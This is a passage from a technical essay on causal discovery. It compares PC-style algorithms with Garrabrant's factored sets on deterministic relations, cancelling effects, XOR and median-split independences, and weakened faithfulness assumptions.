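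Spirtes and colleagues partly close this gap with a wider version of the rule, which uses a list of all the deterministic relations, including that M and X2 determine X1. They prove that every independence the wider rule implies holds, but leave open whether it implies them all. The following example shows that it doesn't. Let A and B each consist of a letter and a digit, with all four chosen independently, and let L record the two letters. Given L, only the digits are unknown, so A and B are independent. But L is a collider between A and B and determines neither of them, so the wider rule leaves the path open and doesn't imply this independence. In a factored set with the letters and digits as factors, the history of A given L contains only A's digit, and the history of B given L contains only B's digit, so A and B are orthogonal given L.

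### Discovery with deterministic relations

Spirtes and colleagues offered no search algorithm for such cases, but others have since done so. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues combine independence tests with a greedy search and add special rules for deterministic nodes. They were concerned with uses such as nuclear safety, where they considered it a serious problem that standard algorithms miss some dependences. *PCD*, a variant of PC in the widely used causal discovery program Tetrad, is designed to detect variables that are exact or nearly exact functions of others and keep them from distorting the search. In our example, such a safeguard would disregard the test of M and Z given X, because M can't vary once X is known. The line M–Z would stay, and the result would be X–M–Z.

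Another approach is to compare whole graphs and choose the one with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. This works if the two bits have separate columns, because the only graph with three arrows that satisfies the condition has X1 and X2 pointing at M and M pointing at Z. If the bits share a column, X → M → Z and M ← X → Z both satisfy it with two arrows, and the method can't choose between them. The outcome depends on how somebody divided the data into variables, which was Garrabrant's original complaint about causal discovery.

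### Setting the mean

An experiment would normally settle a tie like this one, but here we can't run it. We would have to set M while leaving X alone, and Z would then change in the first graph but not in the second. M is the mean of two bits, so we can't change it without changing a bit. If both bits are 0 and we want M to be ½, we have to set either X1 or X2 to 1, and choosing a value for M doesn't determine which.

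Mooij studies a similar ambiguity in systems at equilibrium, such as a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water settles at a depth where as much flows out as in. If we raise the depth to a certain level by narrowing the drain, the outflow will again equal the inflow from the tap once the water settles. If we reach and hold the same depth by continually adding water from a bucket, the outflow rises. So setting the depth does not have a single effect on the outflow.

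In a factored set, changing a factor is unambiguous because the factors vary independently. M is not a factor, so to set it to ½ we have to replace the values of the factors in its history, X1 and X2, with values from some element where M is ½. We can use either 01 or 10, leaving E as it was, and Z becomes ½ + E in both cases. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable relative to another if its history is irrelevant to the other once we know its value. M is counterfactable relative to Z because X and Z are orthogonal given M, so we can say what the reading would have been if the mean had been ½. We can't say what the first bit would have been, because M isn't counterfactable relative to X1.

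## Cancelling effects and even splits: accidental independence

Faithfulness can fail even without deterministic relations, because of the particular probabilities involved. Two influences may cancel exactly, or two values may be exactly equally likely, and the data then contain an independence that the structure doesn't explain. Factored sets don't, in general, protect against these accidental independences. Because the method tests many more variables, some can arise that would never arise with a causal graph.

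### Two effects that cancel

Suppose exercise X makes people eat more, eating M adds to their weight Y, and exercise also reduces weight directly. In suitable units, M = 0.5X + noise and Y = 0.8M − 0.4X + noise, where X and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. The true graph has arrows X → M, M → Y and X → Y. One more unit of exercise adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units of weight through eating and removes 0.4 directly, so X and Y are uncorrelated. Because they are jointly normal, they are also independent.

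PC therefore deletes the line X–Y in its first round of tests. It keeps X–M and M–Y because each pair stays dependent whether or not we condition on the third variable. Since it separated X from Y without conditioning on M, it points both arrows at M and returns X → M ← Y. This graph correctly implies that exercise makes no difference to weight overall. But it also makes weight a cause of eating and implies that dieting wouldn't change anyone's weight, when eating one unit less lowers it by 0.8. The extra test in Conservative PC doesn't help, because X and Y are dependent given M, as they would be if M were a real collider.

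This is a linear version of the problem with the alarm table, which could also come from the graph A → C → B with an added arrow A → B. If that graph is the true one, A is strictly before B and their histories overlap. But a researcher who compiles an orthogonality database from the table will enter A and B as orthogonal, which excludes the true model. A factored set built from the collider satisfies every entry about A, B and C, so tests on those three variables can't expose the mistake.

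### Height and age

A reader of Garrabrant's talk proposed a different kind of case. Record whether each person is above the median height (H) and above the median age (A), and suppose the proportions are these:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| H = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Let D be H XOR A, which is 1 for people who are above one median but not the other. D is 1 with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 among tall, short, old and young people, so it is independent of H and of A. By the XOR argument, the independence of H and D implies that height is strictly before age, and the independence of A and D implies that age is strictly before height. No factored set can satisfy both, so this orthogonality database is not consistent in Garrabrant's sense, which requires at least one model.

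D is independent of each of H and A however strongly the two are associated, because splitting at the median makes every row and column sum to 0.5, so the two cells where H and A differ are always equal. Conversely, if D is not constant, it can be independent of each only when both are evenly split. The earlier XOR table had P(X = 1) = 0.3 and P(V = 1) = 0.2, and raising P(X = 1) to 0.5 turns it into this one. The method concludes that X is strictly before Y at 0.3, but its conclusions contradict each other at 0.5.

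PC makes no mistake if it has only H and A, since it draws an undirected line between them. If we add D as a third column, PC also makes a mistake, because it leaves D without any lines even though H and A together determine D.

The composition rule explains why no model fits. If D is orthogonal to H and to A, it must be orthogonal to the pair. But the pair determines D, so D would be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only if D is constant. The rule can fail for statistical independence. Garrabrant and colleagues show this by encrypting a message with a one-time pad, which XORs it with a key of uniformly random bits. The message is independent of the key and of the encrypted text separately, but not of the two together, since anyone who has both can read it. In the factored set, the histories of the message and the encrypted text overlap, so their independence isn't structural.

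They also use two fair coins, X1 and X2, to explain what "structural" means. X1 is independent of X1 XOR X2, but only because of the exact probabilities, and they mistakenly write that this independence disappears if X1 has a 51% chance of being 0. Whatever the value of X1, X2 is still fair, so the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bias in X1 makes X2 dependent on the XOR, but X1 would become dependent on it only if X2 were biased. One exactly fair coin is therefore enough to cause the contradiction. In the alarm table, A and B both have probability 0.5, so a database that includes tests on A XOR B has no model.

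If both coins are fair, the four outcomes are equally likely, and the first bit, the second bit and their XOR are pairwise independent. Each of the three two-factor factorizations explains only one of these independences, and the distribution gives no reason to prefer one factorization. When readers discussed this problem, Garrabrant welcomed the idea of a symmetric factored set, whose structure would also allow for swapping a factor's values or swapping whole factors. A fair coin would then be an ordinary case. But he warned that independence due to symmetry is not orthogonality. The fundamental theorem would no longer account for every independence, and orthogonality would be harder to infer.

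Composition can fail without any deterministic relation. Suppose a switch and two lights are each on half the time. When the switch is off, the lights are independent, and when it is on, they differ 70% of the time. Either light alone gives no information about the switch, but seeing that the lights differ raises the probability that the switch is on from 0.5 to 0.58. *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence* (Boege, 2025) describes a family of such distributions, in which all eight combinations of switch and lights are possible. So positive probabilities, which guarantee the intersection rule, don't guarantee composition. Jointly normal variables always obey composition, so the exercise example violates faithfulness without violating composition.

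### General position

Both examples break the assumption that lets us infer structure from a single distribution. Garrabrant told a reader that he mostly imagines this distribution in "general position" relative to the structure. Such a distribution has only the independences that the structure forces on it. This requirement is faithfulness when the structure is a causal graph, and it applies to every partition when the structure is a factored set.

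The usual defence of faithfulness is that exceptions have probability zero. Spirtes and colleagues proved this for linear models, and Meek's *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995) proved it for discrete ones. In the exercise example, let a be the effect of X on M, c the effect of M on Y, and b the direct effect of X on Y. X and Y are uncorrelated only if b + ac = 0. If each coefficient can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and those that satisfy the equation form a surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so any smooth probability distribution over the cube gives it probability zero. Every independence that the graph doesn't imply corresponds to such a polynomial equation.

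Garrabrant and colleagues prove the counterpart for factored sets, which is called strong completeness. If two variables are independent in every distribution within some open region, however small, they are orthogonal, because a polynomial that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere. As stated, this is weaker than Meek's theorem, because a set can have positive volume without containing an open region. But a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. Since a finite set has finitely many partitions to test, the stronger result also follows, and both frameworks can give the same defence.

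However, among all possible probability tables for two bits, those in which X is independent of X XOR Y also have measure zero. A reader raised this objection to Garrabrant with the example of owning a car on Monday (X) and on Tuesday (Y). Monday comes first, but if people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, X is not independent of X XOR Y. The independence that the method relies on therefore also requires a coincidence, that the two rates are equal. Garrabrant answered that X is before Y if X and X XOR Y are orthogonal, but that X can also be before Y when they are not orthogonal.

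That is correct, but it doesn't explain why we should treat one coincidence as evidence of structure and another as an accident. We can explain this better with a Bayesian argument. Suppose we give every structure a positive prior probability and spread the probability smoothly over the parameters within each structure. An independence then has a positive probability overall, because some structures force it, but zero probability under the structures that don't. Once we observe it, only the structures that force it remain.

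The reply depends on the prior, and no smooth distribution over parameters describes the following cases. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that some mechanism keeps two effects in balance and a 90% chance that the graph is a collider. If both predict the same data, the odds stay at nine to one however much data arrives. The median split is a clearer exception, since the researcher chose the probability of 0.5. Whoever generated the encryption key also chose that probability, to make the message and the encrypted text independent.

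### Balance in nature and in samples

Researchers disagree about whether exact balances are common outside such designs. In *Homogeneity, Selection, and the Faithfulness Condition*, Steel (2006) answered critics who thought they were. He argued that the circumstances they described make exceptions to faithfulness probable only if the population has a uniformity he calls homogeneity, which is typically absent where researchers apply the faithfulness condition. For instance, if exercise makes some people lose weight and others gain it, there is no particular reason for the average effect to be exactly zero.

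Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, pointed to evolved systems that maintain an equilibrium as a source of violations. A thermostat works similarly. Cold weather cools a house but also switches on the heating, and the better the thermostat, the less the indoor temperature depends on the weather. Such systems move towards cancellation, so a smooth distribution over their parameters describes them poorly. Andersen also argued that an approximate balance can cause the same problems for inference from data as an exact one.

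This example supports her second point. If the direct effect of exercise on weight is −0.38 instead of −0.4, faithfulness holds, but the correlation between X and Y is only about 0.016. A test at the usual 5% level needs roughly 32,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting it. With fewer observations, PC will often delete the line and reverse the arrow between eating and weight, as it does when the cancellation is exact.

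The XOR test has the same weakness. With P(X = 1) = 0.3, about 80 observations give an 80% chance of detecting that Y and X XOR Y are dependent. With P(X = 1) = 0.49, the same chance requires about 30,000. A researcher with fewer will often accept both independences and be left with no model.

PC is pointwise consistent, which means that for any one faithful distribution it almost always gives the right answer once the sample is large enough. It is not uniformly consistent, because some faithful distributions are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, so no single sample size is large enough for all of them. Zhang and Spirtes obtained uniform consistency by assuming strong faithfulness. For normal variables, this requires the correlation between any two variables, given any set that doesn't d-separate them, to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value. With a fixed number of variables, λ can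 shrink roughly as 1/√n for n observations, which is 0.01 for a sample of 10,000. For large graphs the formula is √(q log p / n), where p is the number of variables and q is the largest number of neighbours any of them has. With 1,000 variables, at most five neighbours each and 10,000 observations, the threshold is about 0.06.

Requiring a margin undoes the measure-zero argument, because each surface of unfaithful parameters becomes a layer with some thickness. A graph with three variables and three arrows has six surfaces, two for each pair of variables, one with and one without conditioning on the third. If the coefficients in the exercise example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a threshold of 0.01 excludes about 6% of the combinations. In about half of these, an arrow is very weak, and in the rest the paths nearly cancel. Larger and denser graphs have more surfaces, which also curve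 more and so take up more room. Uhler and colleagues found that the excluded share of the parameter space can be surprisingly large even with ten variables, two neighbours per variable on average and a threshold of 0.01.

They concluded that PC has fundamental limits, and suggested that other methods based on partial correlations may share them. Methods that score whole graphs are also affected. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, evaluated neural networks that search for the graph with the best penalised likelihood. They found that faithfulness is likely to fail at any reasonable sample size, and that its failure directly harms these methods' performance.

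### Weaker assumptions and detectable failures

Some failures of faithfulness can be detected from the independences, so a method can check for them instead of assuming they don't occur. Suppose X decides whether a lamp Z shines red or green when it is on, and a sensor Y responds only to whether the lamp is on. The graph is the chain X → Z → Y, but X and Y are independent even when we don't condition on Z. This violates orientation-faithfulness, which applies to two variables that share a neighbour but have no arrow between them. If the neighbour is a collider, the two variables must be dependent given every set that contains it; otherwise, they must be dependent given every set that omits it. Conservative PC detects that X and Y are independent both with and without conditioning on Z, and leaves the lines undirected.

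A factored set doesn't need this repair. We can use three factors: X, whether the lamp is on, and the sensor's error. The history of X then contains only X, and the history of Y contains the other two factors, so X and Y are orthogonal. They remain orthogonal given Z. The independence that is accidental for the chain is therefore structural here.

Cancelling effects violate adjacency-faithfulness, and in the exercise example we can't detect the failure, because the independences are exactly those a collider would produce. Zhang and Spirtes single out this kind of case with triangle-faithfulness, which applies the two requirements of orientation-faithfulness to three variables that all have arrows between them. They prove that, given the Markov and minimality conditions, any undetectable failure of faithfulness violates triangle-faithfulness, so this is the only part of faithfulness we need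 to assume.

The XOR of two fair bits also violates adjacency-faithfulness, but this violation can be detected. PC deletes all three lines, which implies that the three variables are jointly independent, and testing one bit against the other two together shows that they aren't. Marx, Gretton and Mooij designed their 2020 assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, for such relations. It allows a variable to be independent of each of two related variables as long as it depends on the two together. They adapted an existing algorithm to search for pairs as well as single variables, and proved that the algorithm finds a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the others. With only the three bits, the algorithm still can't determine which one is the effect, since each is the XOR of the other two.

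| Case | What fails in the graph | Do the independences reveal it? | In a factored set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling effects | Adjacency- and triangle-faithfulness | No | A false entry may go unnoticed |
| Lamp and sensor | Orientation-faithfulness | Yes | Nothing fails |
| XOR of fair bits | Adjacency-faithfulness | Yes | No model fits |

For factored sets, the closest equivalent to these repairs is checking that the database is consistent. The median split leads to an explicit contradiction, from which the researcher can tell that some independence is accidental, but not which one. Dropping the entry for A and D puts height before age, dropping the entry for H and D puts age before height, and dropping both yields no order. Dropping both resembles what Conservative PC does, and is allowed because a database needn't have an entry for every combination of partitions. But neither the 2021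 paper nor the 2024 one gives a rule for choosing which entries to drop, or a counterpart to triangle-faithfulness that would identify the failures that no test can detect.

They also don't set a margin like λ, although the method has to deal with more near-misses. A complete database for four outcomes covers 15³ = 3,375 combinations of three partitions, and one for three binary variables covers about 70 billion.

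Garrabrant also suggests inferring time directly from the probabilities, without first deciding which variables are orthogonal. A model with n binary factors has n adjustable probabilities, whereas a table with k outcomes has k − 1. If k − 1 is larger than n, the model can produce only a small subset of the possible tables, and data that fall in that subset are evidence for the model even if the table contains no independences. This would avoid the individual independence tests. But a different model could also produce a table in that subset if its parameters happened to have the right values, so the inference would still depend on assuming general position.
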